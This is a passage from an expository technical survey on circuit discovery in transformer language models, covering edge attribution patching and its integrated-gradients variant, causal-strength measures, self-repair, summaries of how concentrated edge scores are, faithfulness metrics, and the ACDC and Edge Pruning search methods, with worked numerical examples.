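Say the activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4. Zero ablation gives the true statement a dose of −4, which pushes the neuron four times as far towards "false" as the false statement does. It gives the false statement a dose of +4, which makes the original signal four times as strong instead of removing it. Mean ablation is about neutral on average in their data, but a pair whose two activations are close together can still receive a large dose. When resampling from a random prompt, the dose depends on which prompt is drawn.

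The matched corrupted prompt seems the best default for measuring a task signal, because the researcher knows what has changed. However, it can't detect anything the two prompts have in common.

### Estimating every cut at once

Cutting each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges separately on 1,000 prompts would take over 32 million forward passes (runs of the model). *Beyond Patching* (2026) gives the need for a separate forward pass per edge as the reason for approximating the effects with gradients.

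Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Hanna and colleagues credit to Neel Nanda, estimates the effect of cutting the edge from $u$ to $v$ as

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_{x_v} L .$$

$L$ is a loss, such as the negative logit difference. The gradient $\nabla_{x_v} L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each of the 768 numbers in the reader's input. Multiplying each rate by the change the cut would make to that number, then adding up the products, gives the estimated change in loss.

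All edges into the same input share one gradient. GPT-2 small has 157 sources and 445 reader inputs (three for each of the 144 heads, one for each MLP block and one for the output), so scoring every edge takes only 157 differences and 445 gradients. Two forward passes give all the differences, and one backward pass gives all the gradients.

The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate as at the clean prompt. *SAGE* (2024) points out that nothing guarantees this, and attention is an obvious place for the assumption to fail. Suppose a head splits its attention between "Mary" and "John", and "Mary" scores 10 points higher on the clean prompt and 10 points lower on the corrupted one. The attention on "Mary" then falls from almost 1 to almost 0. But at the clean prompt the attention is so close to its maximum that it changes by only 0.000045 per point of difference between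 the scores. Multiplying by the full 20 points gives an estimated change of 0.0009, about a thousandth of the true one.

With KL divergence from the intact model's output as the loss, the problem affects every edge. Before any edge is cut, the divergence on the clean prompt is at its minimum of zero, so all the gradients are zero.

Hanna and colleagues address this with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions and average the gradients:

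$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_v} L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right).$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $m$ is the number of steps (they use 5). If the gap in the attention example moved evenly from −10 to 10, five steps would give an estimate of 0.86, while the true change is almost exactly 1.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes each gradient in the middle of a step instead of at its end, which makes the error shrink with the square of the number of steps. This doesn't help in the attention example with five steps because the curve is too steep, and the estimate would be 1.14. With ten steps, both versions come within 0.01 of the correct value.

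EAP can also overestimate an edge's effect. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared EAP scores with real cuts and found a fairly weak correlation ($R^2$ = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, so EAP's estimates were about twice the real effects. For the most extreme edge, the effect levelled off as the edge's value moved towards the corrupted one, while EAP extended the initial slope in a straight line.

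The version that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses for whole components has a further weakness. It adds up the scores over token positions, so a positive effect at one position can cancel a negative one at another.

Hanna and colleagues tested both methods against real cuts on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's correlation with the real effects was above 0.8 on every task, and EAP's was always lower. But EAP-IG's estimates weren't consistently closer to the real values, and EAP ranked the full set of edges more accurately. EAP-IG did better among roughly the top 50 edges, where accuracy matters most. Its remaining errors may arise because it blends the whole prompt, so every other edge is partly corrupted when it takes a gradient, whereas a real cut leaves the other edges clean.

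The difference between EAP and EAP-IG matters when their scores are used to choose which edges to keep. On subject–verb agreement, EAP, unlike EAP-IG, failed to give a high score to the edge from the embedding to the first MLP block, and its circuits preserved none of the behaviour until they had 1,000 edges.

Real cuts didn't always find the best circuit either. On IOI, scores from real cuts led to circuits that preserved over 80% of the logit difference, against about 60% for both approximations. But on a task of naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems"), EAP-IG with KL divergence found a circuit that preserved all of the behaviour, and real cuts did not. Hanna and colleagues suspect, though, that the EAP-IG circuit left out heads that make the right answer less likely. Even an exact score only measures the effect of cutting one edge while all the others stay intact, so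 it is a poor guide to the effect of cutting several edges if their effects interact.

### A strength measured in bits

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, define the strength of an edge for causal graphs in general. They treat the edge from $X$ to $Y$ as a wire. Cutting it leaves an open end at $Y$, which they feed with an independent draw $x'$ from the overall distribution of $X$. If $Z$ stands for the other inputs to $Y$, then after the cut

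$$P_{X \to Y}(y \mid z) = \sum_{x'} P(y \mid x', z)\, P(x').$$

The causal strength is the KL divergence between the original joint distribution of all the variables and the distribution after the cut:

$$\mathfrak{C}_{X \to Y} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_{X \to Y}).$$

Their example is a vaccine that older people request more often but that protects them less. Let $X$ be a person's decision to get vaccinated, $Y$ infection and $Z$ age. Cutting the edge from $X$ to $Y$ corresponds to handing out the same number of doses at random. The edge's strength measures how much this would change who gets infected.

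They chose the definition to satisfy five postulates:

- If a set of edges has zero strength, the graph must still be consistent with the observed distribution after someone removes them.
- If the edge from $X$ to $Y$ is the whole graph, its strength is the mutual information $I(X;Y)$.
- The strength depends only on how $Y$ responds to its direct inputs and on the joint distribution of those inputs.
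- The strength is at least the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ when one already knows the other inputs to $Y$.
- If a set of edges has zero strength, so does every smaller set within it.

Janzing and colleagues don't claim that every reasonable measure has to meet all five postulates. Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, object to a consequence of the last one. A contraceptive pill might raise the risk of thrombosis directly while lowering it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a risk factor. If the two effects cancelled exactly, taking the pill wouldn't change the risk. But the postulate would still require the combined strength of all the edges to be nonzero, because each route has some strength.

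They also complain that the measure doesn't correspond to a clear causal question, such as how much $Y$ would change if $X$ changed from one given value to another. A related problem is that the measure depends on how often events occur. Winning a lottery changes a person's spending a great deal, but so few people win that the mutual information between winning and spending is close to zero.

The cancellation is a serious problem for measuring a source's total effect. It matters less for finding the edges a model uses, since two opposing edges are both in use even if their effects cancel. The negative name movers in the IOI circuit are an example.

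Patching an edge with its value from another prompt is close to what Janzing and colleagues propose. In both methods, the receiving component gets a value the source could have produced, and its other inputs do not change. But Janzing and colleagues draw that value independently, while a matched corrupted prompt keeps the sentence and changes only one name. Whatever else the source encodes about the sentence therefore mostly stays the same.

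The two methods also measure the change in different places. Janzing and colleagues measure it at the reader, while patching measures it at the model's output. This matters a lot in a transformer, whose nodes are deterministic. If every different vector from the source leads to a different output from the reader, their measure of the edge's strength equals the entropy of what the source writes, which could be infinite with unlimited precision. Applied literally, the measure would rank most edges inside a transformer by how varied their sources' outputs are, even if nothing later in the model used that variation.

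### Why the strengths do not add up

Suppose a reader computes $Y = X_1 \text{ XOR } X_2$, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The inputs are independent, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing $X_1$ alone doesn't help predict $Y$, so the mutual information between $X_1$ and $Y$ is zero. The same is true of $X_2$.

Cutting either edge has a large effect, though. The intact system has four possible combinations of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Y$, each with probability 1/4. After a cut, $Y$ no longer depends on the true inputs, and all eight combinations have probability 1/8. Each of the original four is now half as likely, so the KL divergence is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. Cutting both edges produces the same eight combinations, so their joint strength is also 1 bit.

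Now let $Y = A \text{ OR } B$, where $A$ and $B$ copy the same evenly split bit. If someone cuts the edge from $A$, nothing changes when the bit is 1, because $B$ is still 1. When the bit is 0, the random replacement makes $Y$ wrong half the time. The strength is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 1 = 0.5 \text{ bits},$$

and the same for $B$. If someone cuts both edges, two independent draws replace the copies, and $Y$ is 0 only a quarter of the time. The strength of the pair is

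$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 4 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \tfrac{4}{3} = 1.21 \text{ bits}.$$

This is more than the two single strengths combined, and more than the one bit that $A$ and $B$ carry together. The extra 0.21 bits arise because the independent draws can disagree, which the original copies never do. Patching both edges from one randomly drawn corrupted prompt would keep the replacements in agreement and give a strength of exactly 1 bit.

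Redundancy can completely hide an edge's contribution. Janzing and colleagues describe a node that takes a majority vote among three copies of one bit. If one copy is wrong, the other two outvote it, so each edge has zero strength on its own. The three edges together have a strength of 1 bit.

In these examples, the share of the signal that one edge carries depends on which of the three calculations in the table we use.

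| Reader | Strength of one edge | Strength of all edges | Share lost if only this edge is cut | Share kept if all the others are cut | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two independent bits | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| OR of two copies | 0.5 | 1.21 | 41% | 59% | 50% |
| Majority of three copies | 0 | 1 | 0% | 58% | 33% |

Cutting an XOR edge removes the whole signal, unless the other edge has already been cut, in which case it changes nothing further. To compute an edge's Shapley share, a concept from game theory, one cuts the edges one at a time, records how much the strength changes when that edge is cut, and averages over every possible order. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, use this kind of average to measure the contributions of nodes. They note that the 2013 measure was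 never meant to provide contributions, since the sum over causes would then need a clear meaning. Shapley shares add up to 100%, but computing them exactly for thousands of edges would require infeasibly many combinations, so in practice one would have to sample.

Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, count joint effects separately. They vary the inputs independently, with each value equally likely, and split the information about the output into what each input provides alone and what only the combination provides. For XOR, each input alone provides 0 bits and the combination provides 1 bit. For OR, each input alone provides 0.31 bits and the combination provides 0.19, which add up to the total of 0.81 bits. However, the OR figures assume independent inputs, and $A$ and $B$ never vary independently in the original example.

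Strengths do add up when the edges lead to different readers, but their total over the whole graph can be far larger than the amount of information in it. For example, if a source sends the same bit to 100 readers that copy it, the 100 edges have a combined strength of 100 bits.

Cutting more edges can even reduce the effect. Suppose $X$ copies $Z$, which is 0 nine times in ten, and the reader computes $X \text{ XOR } Z$, which is always 0. Cutting one edge into the reader gives a strength of 0.47 bits, but cutting both gives only 0.29 bits, because two independent draws still usually agree.

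A statement like "the top 100 edges carry 90% of the signal" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether 90% is the edges' share of the summed scores, what the model loses without them, or what it keeps with only them.

### Self-repair

The majority vote resembles what interpretability researchers call self-repair, as when the backup name movers in GPT-2 small make up for the loss of the ordinary ones. According to Ahmad and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues found self-repair between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda attributed part of it to layer normalisation and part to a few neurons that counteract an earlier head, and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

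Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components involved were already opposing the signal before any damage, rather than reacting to damage as the name suggests. Suppose a head adds 4 to the right answer's lead, and a later neuron subtracts a quarter of whatever the head adds, for a net effect of 3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the lead falls by 3 instead of 4. This looks like repair, even though the neuron follows the same rule as before.

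To test this, they used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, which had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, they found one or two core neurons that accounted for 53–57% of the model's margin in favor of the right answer. They then varied the strength of these neurons' signal by degrees, instead of deleting it, and measured how much later components, such as other neurons, contributed.

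If a component switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Instead, the contributions mostly followed straight lines:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

Here $\gamma$ is how much the component's contribution depends on the core's signal, and "own" is the part that doesn't depend on it. Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the core. Lines fitted to doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at half doses with an out-of-sample $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. Slopes tended to be steeper where the two components' weights were better aligned, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Layer normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that was checked.

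In a repeat of the test on indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven opposed the signal.

This is good evidence that apparent repair can come from opposition that was already there, but it doesn't show that all of it does. The main experiments cover a single true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the 52 out of 68 isn't an estimate for components in general. The response also stops being linear beyond a dose of −1, which zero ablation can easily pass.

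Cutting edges one at a time can reveal opposing effects that removing a whole node hides. In the example with the head and the neuron, cutting only the edge from the head to the output lowers the lead by 4, because the neuron still receives the head's signal and subtracts 1. Cutting only the edge from the head to the neuron raises the lead by 1. Removing the head combines the two effects and lowers the lead by 3.

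Cutting edges one at a time still can't reveal true redundancy, though, as in the majority vote.

### Scoring edges from a single prompt

Some methods don't cut anything. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, score an edge by how close its vector is to the sum it joins. If $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, they calculate

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1,\; 0\right),$$

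where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. An edge's importance is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all the vectors in the sum. If $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ add up to $(3, 1)$, their proximities are 3 and 1, so their importances are 75% and 25%.

The method starts from the final vector at the top of the model, keeps the incoming edges whose importance is above a threshold (0.03 in one experiment), and repeats the process from the nodes those edges come from. This graph differs from the usual one because its nodes are token representations after each attention or MLP block, and the vector that passes unchanged from one block to the next also counts as an edge. The method needs only one forward pass. Its reported time for IOI is 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search that cuts edges.

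On IOI in GPT-2 small, the routes Ferrando and Voita found consisted mostly of heads from the known circuit, but they also included several heads outside it that were active on nearly every prompt. Subtracting the results for prompts with three different names removed these generic heads, because they do the same job on both kinds of prompt. Patching had left them out for the same reason. Heads that attend to the previous token were also important on both kinds of prompt.

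Ferrando and Voita use a second task to argue that patching depends too much on the choice of contrast prompt. In "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the model should give a number above 41. The original study of this task used a contrast prompt whose start year ended in "01". Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads were important for both prompts, which makes sense because finding a number above 01 still requires a comparison. When they used "00" instead, the heads that make the comparison were less important for the contrast prompt than for the 1741 prompt.

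But closeness to a sum doesn't measure causal effect. Suppose $(5, 0)$, $(-3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ add up to $(2, 1)$. The formula gives the two large vectors zero importance and assigns all of it to $(0, 1)$, although removing $(5, 0)$ would change the sum much more. Such opposing signals are common in the IOI circuit, so the method could overlook edges that a cut would reveal. It seems most useful for finding the general machinery that a contrast hides. Cutting the edges it selects can then test whether they affect the answer.

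## Measuring how concentrated the signal is

To tell whether a few edges dominate, one has to summarise all the edge scores, and common summaries of the same scores can differ by a factor of 200.

### Summarising a list of scores

Suppose a graph has six edges, with scores of +5, +3, +2, +1, −4 and −3. An edge with a positive score raises the right answer's lead over the wrong one, and an edge with a negative score lowers it. For simplicity, this example treats the scores as additive, although those of real edges often aren't. The net score is 4, and the absolute total, which ignores the signs, is 18.

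The simplest measure is how many edges it takes to reach 90% of the total, starting with the largest. For the absolute total, the target is 16.2, and it takes five edges. For the net total, the target is 3.6, and the +5 edge is enough by itself. If we count only the positive scores, which add up to 11, it takes three edges.

Two other measures convert the scores into an effective number of edges. Both start from each edge's share of the absolute total, $p_e = |s_e| / \sum |s|$. The participation ratio is

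$$\frac{1}{\sum_e p_e^2} = \frac{\left(\sum_e |s_e|\right)^2}{\sum_e s_e^2} = \frac{18^2}{64} = 5.1 .$$

The other measure is $2^H$, where $H = -\sum_e p_e \log_2 p_e$ is the entropy of the shares. Here $H$ is 2.44 bits, which gives 5.4 edges. If $n$ edges have equal scores and the rest score zero, both measures equal $n$.

Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure inequality of income, and it works for edges too. With the absolute scores in ascending order, $x_1 \le \dots \le x_n$, it is

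$$G = \frac{2\sum_i i\,x_i}{n \sum_i x_i} - \frac{n+1}{n} .$$

It is 0 when all edges have the same score and close to 1 when one edge out of many has everything.

The table compares the six edges with a second list, in which one edge has half of the absolute total and 1,000 weak edges share the other half equally.

| Measure | Six edges | One strong edge and 1,000 weak ones |
|---|---|---|
| Edges for 90% of the absolute total | 5 | 801 |
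| Participation ratio | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| Effective number from entropy | 5.4 | 63 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The participation ratio squares each edge's share of the signal, so weak edges barely affect it. The ratio can therefore be low even when weak edges together carry half the signal. Of the four measures, the 90% count is the least likely to understate their contribution.

The Gini coefficient also depends on how many edges score zero. Adding 994 such edges to the six would raise it from 0.24 to 0.995 and leave the other three measures unchanged. A researcher could therefore make the signal look more concentrated just by including more zero-scoring edges in the graph.

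All the measures in the table ignore signs. Dividing by the net score takes signs into account, but the count then depends on how much the edges cancel. Suppose ten edges each score +1, so it takes nine to reach 90% of the total. If we add opposing edges that total −8, the net falls to 2, and two of the original edges are enough to reach 90% of it, although those ten haven't changed. The count measures how many of the strongest edges one would have to cut to remove 90% of the net, assuming their effects are additive.

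The absolute total has the opposite problem, because two edges that score +100 and −100 on every prompt would dominate it even if they always cancelled.

### Necessary and sufficient sets

A set of edges is necessary if cutting the whole set makes the model lose its answer, and sufficient if the model keeps its answer after every other edge is cut. If two edges carry copies of the same signal, either one is sufficient, but the model loses its answer only when both are cut, so only the pair is necessary. If each edge instead carries half of what a downstream component needs, cutting either one loses the answer, so each is necessary but only the pair is sufficient.

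*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures a circuit's accuracy when the edges outside it carry values from other prompts. It then measures the accuracy of the rest of the model without the circuit, which should be close to zero. It also compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit beats all of its random sets.

In the six-edge example, cutting the +5 edge lowers the net from 4 to −1, so the model gives the wrong answer. Keeping only the +5 edge preserves the right answer, so this edge is both necessary and sufficient. But keeping only the +1 edge also preserves the right answer, because the −4 and −3 edges are gone too. Sufficiency is therefore easy to meet when the test also removes the edges that favor the wrong answer.

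### The faithfulness curve

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define a circuit's faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every edge cut. A circuit that does no better than the fully cut model scores 0, and one that matches the full model's logit difference scores 1. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out edges that oppose the answer.

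A single score depends on how many edges the researcher kept, so Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to 100%, and summarise the curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line $f = 1$, and zero is best:

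$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk .$$

Here $k$ is the share of edges in the circuit. CPR favours methods that find edges supporting the right answer, while CMD is meant for methods that find any edge with a strong effect.

The two scores can rank the same methods in opposite orders. The table shows faithfulness as the six edges are added one at a time, in descending order of either signed score or absolute score (where +3 and −3 tie, and +3 goes first).

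| Order | 0 edges | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 0 | 1.25 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2 | 1 | 1.83 | 1.00 |
| Absolute | 0 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

The signed order has the better CPR, and the absolute order has the better CMD. But faithfulness in the absolute order falls from 1.25 to 0.25 when the −4 edge enters, even though that edge has the second-largest effect. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticises CMD because drops like this penalise methods that correctly identify strong negative components.

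Neither area measures concentration well. Suppose one method finds a perfect circuit with 0.1% of the edges, and another preserves nothing until it has 1%. In GPT-2 small's graph of 32,491 edges, those circuits have about 32 and 325 edges. Yet both methods get a CPR above 0.99, because circuit sizes below 1% cover only a hundredth of the horizontal axis. The left end of the curve shows concentration much better than the total area does.

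MIB can also score circuits made of units other than edges. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), keeping a node counts as keeping all its outgoing edges, and keeping one of the 768 numbers it writes counts as 1/768 of that. This puts the circuits on a common scale, but finding a single number is still very different from finding a whole edge.

### From 24,000 units to 53

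Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, shows how much the choice of total matters in real models. The units are single MLP neurons and attention channels, where a channel is one of the 64 numbers in a head's averaged value vector. Oskin trained the main model from scratch with GPT-2 small's architecture, which has 46,080 of these units. Each unit's score is how much its output directly adds to the logit of the predicted token. This is in effect the strength of the edge from the unit to the output, so it leaves out the unit's effects through other units.

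Oskin analyzed 115 predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.3. The median number of units needed to reach 90% of the absolute total was 23,971, compared with 11,974 for the positive total and 53 for the net. Across eighteen models, the number needed for the absolute total ranged from about 3,000 to 200,000. In the twelve models that other people had trained, the number needed for the net ranged from 31 to 330.

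In the main model, the contributions against the predicted token add up to about 20 times the net (what remains after opposing contributions cancel), so those in its favour must add up to about 21 times the net. The 53 units said to "carry 90% of the prediction" therefore supply 90% only of the net, and about 4% of the total contribution in the token's favour.

Oskin also tested the units by removing them at the position where the model makes its prediction. Removing units in ranked order changed the predicted token after a median of 13 units, while removing random units changed at most 5% of predictions. This median excludes the 27% of predictions that never changed, even when Oskin removed the whole set that accounts for 90% of the net. Including them would raise the median. The removals lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42–50% of what the scores implied, because the remaining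 units compensated.

To find a sufficient set, Oskin starts from the necessary one and sets every other unit at that position to zero. If the predicted token changes, the search finds the kept unit that has lost the most input and restores the units that supply it. Once the right token returns, the search removes every unit that isn't needed to produce it. The median sufficient set had 8 units. Eight random units never produced the right token in any of the 115 predictions for which the search succeeded, and the eight units with the highest scores did in 7% of them. Oskin had already excluded the 12% of predictions for which the token embedding alone was enough.

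These controls are good evidence that the eight units aren't arbitrary, but the units aren't unique either. When Oskin started the search from random units, the resulting set had a median Jaccard index of 0.31 with the original (the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either). A fifth of the pairs had no units in common. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) uses the same index to check whether circuits found from different samples of prompts contain the same edges.

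The search also leaves every other position in the text intact. In an IOI sentence, the duplicate-token heads at the second "John" would still run but wouldn't count toward the eight. Oskin also traced the inputs of the 53 units back through the lower layers, which brought the total to 736 units, or 1.6% of the model. Even this trace stays at one position and doesn't follow attention channels back to the words they draw from.

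In the twelve models that other people had trained, the median size of the sufficient sets ranged from 2 to 16 units across models, and was 2 in both 7-billion-parameter models. But for one of these, Qwen2.5 7B, the search succeeded on only 32 of 60 predictions, so its median may describe only the easier cases.

Oskin acknowledges several other limits:

- Counting whole heads instead of channels reduces the 53 to 24.
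- The scores favour late layers. The later half of the main model gets about twice as much credit as the earlier half, but removing its top 16 units changes 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half.
- Less confident predictions depend on more units.
- A badly trained model can look extremely concentrated. In the worst training run, a single unit accounted for 90% of the net.

### Is the opposition part of the computation?

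To justify dividing by the net, Oskin argues that most of the cancelling mass comes from routine work, such as moving information between layers and keeping the residual stream organised. One test of this used pairs of positions that share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. If the model actively suppressed the losing token, the contributions against that token should be unusually large.

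In the main model, the contributions against the losing token were 0.96 times as large as those in its favour. This ratio was 0.97 for another likely token and 1.02 for a random one. Removing the eight units that most opposed the losing token raised its logit by only 0.3.

Oskin also fitted a fixed linear map to each layer to predict what the layer adds to the residual stream from the vector it receives. The maps accounted for 74% of the length of the main model's updates, or 55% of their squared length. Replacing one layer's output with the map's prediction left the predicted token unchanged in a median of 92% of cases. But a predictable update can still matter to the task, because a fixed map can carry task information from one layer to the next.

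The test on pairs of positions is good evidence that most opposition isn't aimed at a particular token. But the number of necessary units still depends on the opposition, even if it is the same for every token. In the six-edge example, cutting the +5 edge changes the answer only because the −4 and −3 edges are there. Without them, the other three positive edges would be enough.

Some opposition also seems specific, as with the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. Oskin cites McDougall and colleagues, who describe heads that suppress a token the model is about to copy. A median over ordinary text could easily miss a few such heads. But Oskin also cites Janiak and colleagues, who found that later components in a four-layer model mostly erased one head's output, which does look like housekeeping.

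Zeroing the opposition also makes the sufficiency test easier. When Oskin kept only the units that account for 90% of the net, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases if the other units' outputs were set to zero, but in only 5% if they were replaced with their averages and 3% if they were replaced with values from other inputs. The choice of replacement mattered much less for necessity, since removing the same units changed 74–81% of predictions, depending on the replacement. These percentages aren't for the eight-unit sets. For small sufficient sets, Oskin used a different search to test the linear map as a background instead of zeros. The median was 18 units, compared with 16.

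Dividing by the net can also fail outright. In another training run of the main model, four attention channels wrote almost the same large vector at every position. Only one or two units were needed to reach 90% of the net, but this rose to 94 when Oskin subtracted each unit's average output. Oskin reports that Chen and colleagues found their ranking was no better than chance when they divided by the net at every step of a longer trace.

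For a particular task, it would be better to score each edge by the difference in its contribution between a clean and a corrupted prompt, and to report both totals. This would avoid assuming that every negative contribution is housekeeping.

### How the test changes the score

Faithfulness depends on how researchers cut the rest of the model as well as on the circuit itself. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

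- how finely to divide the graph
- whether to cut nodes, edges or whole paths
- what value to put in their place
- which token positions to include
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

They then retested the IOI circuit. The original study had replaced the nodes outside the circuit with their averages, treating each token position separately, and found that the circuit preserved 87% of the logit difference. Cutting edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100%. This is a concern because the original claim was about particular edges at particular positions, so cutting edges at those positions should be the fairest test. A score over 100% means the edges outside the circuit reduce the logit difference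 on balance, so the circuit leaves out part of what the model does.

Using values from other prompts instead of averages lowered the scores, as did cutting at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies. Scores were higher for sentences that mention the repeated name first, and they rose with the number of prompts averaged.

The percentage of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. The original study averaged first. When Miller and colleagues calculated percentages first, the average was substantially higher, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands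 of percent.

They show that some of these choices have no right answer, using a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing that edge's value with its value on another input changes nothing, so by that test the edge isn't part of the circuit, but replacing it with zero destroys the position information, so by that test it is.

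In earlier work, three automated searches failed to recover the "correct" circuit. The searches replaced activations with values from other inputs, but the circuit had been defined by zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues defined the circuit using the same kind of replacement as the searches, and had all three searches cut edges, every search recovered it perfectly. The choice of replacement therefore partly determines the task. In IOI, zero ablation also tests how the model decides that a name should come next, while replacing activations with averages over similar sentences does not, because the averages preserve that information.

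Later work finds that faithfulness scores are unstable even when the method stays the same. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimated how much a circuit's faithfulness score could differ between two samples of 200 test prompts. The median difference was 5.6 percentage points. In one case it was about 122 points, because the model scored almost the same with every edge cut as it did intact, which left the denominator of the faithfulness score close to zero.

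*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness scores vary widely between prompts even when each prompt has its own circuit of the same size. It attributes most poor scores to how the faithfulness measure interacts with the distribution of edge scores, not to missing important edges. The six-edge example shows how this could happen. When edges are added in order of absolute score, faithfulness is 1.25 with one edge, 0.25 with two and 1 with three, so a low score at one size may only mean that the last edge added opposes the answer.

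## How few connections are enough in ordinarily trained models

Published circuits for transformers range from three edges to several thousand. Automated searches found most of them, and a search's rule for keeping an edge affects how many edges remain and which ones.

### Searching by cuts and by learned masks

Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023 with an algorithm called automatic circuit discovery (ACDC). It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the clean value with the value from a corrupted prompt, and removes the edge if this changes the model's output by less than a chosen threshold.

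ACDC keeps earlier cuts in place as it tests each edge, so the order of testing matters. If two edges carry copies of the same signal, ACDC discards whichever it tests first, because cutting that edge does no damage, and the other then becomes necessary. The search is also slow because it runs the model for every edge. When Bhaskar and colleagues ran ACDC on GPT-2 small with one GPU, it took over five hours for 200 IOI sentences and over eleven hours for 400.

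Their own method, Edge Pruning, adjusts all the edges together. Each edge has a mask $m$, which works like the keep-or-cut switch in Hanna and colleagues' formula but can take any value between 0 and 1. An edge with a mask of 0.3 carries 30% of its clean value and 70% of its corrupted one. Gradient descent changes only the masks, not the model's weights. Because each node now reads its own mixture, the program has to store every node's output separately instead of keeping a single running sum, which takes a lot of memory.

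A mask of 0.3 doesn't say whether the edge belongs in the circuit, so the method pushes masks towards 0 or 1. At each training step it draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 for each mask and computes

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \log\alpha\right), \qquad m = \min\bigl(1, \max(0,\; 1.2s - 0.1)\bigr).$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\beta$ is fixed, and the method learns $\alpha$ for each edge. The mask is exactly 0 when $s$ is below 1/12 and exactly 1 when $s$ is above 11/12.

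The loss combines the KL divergence between the full model's output and the masked model's with a penalty for missing a target share of cut edges. This target rises gradually during training. Bhaskar and colleagues also gave each node a mask that can switch off all its outgoing edges, because without it the search tended to keep too many edges. At the end, a cutoff rounds every mask to 0 or 1.

On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning found a circuit with 1.2% of GPT-2 small's edges (about 390) that matched an ACDC circuit with 3.2%. When both methods kept 3.4% of the edges, the KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 nats for Edge Pruning and 0.92 for ACDC. Choosing randomly between the two names would give 0.69. Edge Pruning also perfectly recovered the circuits of two small transformers compiled from known programs.

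Bhaskar and colleagues applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B on the task of evaluating expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". The circuit had 1,041 of the model's 3.87 million edges when the prompt gave an instruction, and 1,464 when it gave three worked examples instead. Both circuits were only two or three percentage points less accurate than the full model. However, they gave the same answer as the full model on only 90–91% of expressions, so they got some expressions right that the model got wrong.

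### The counts side by side

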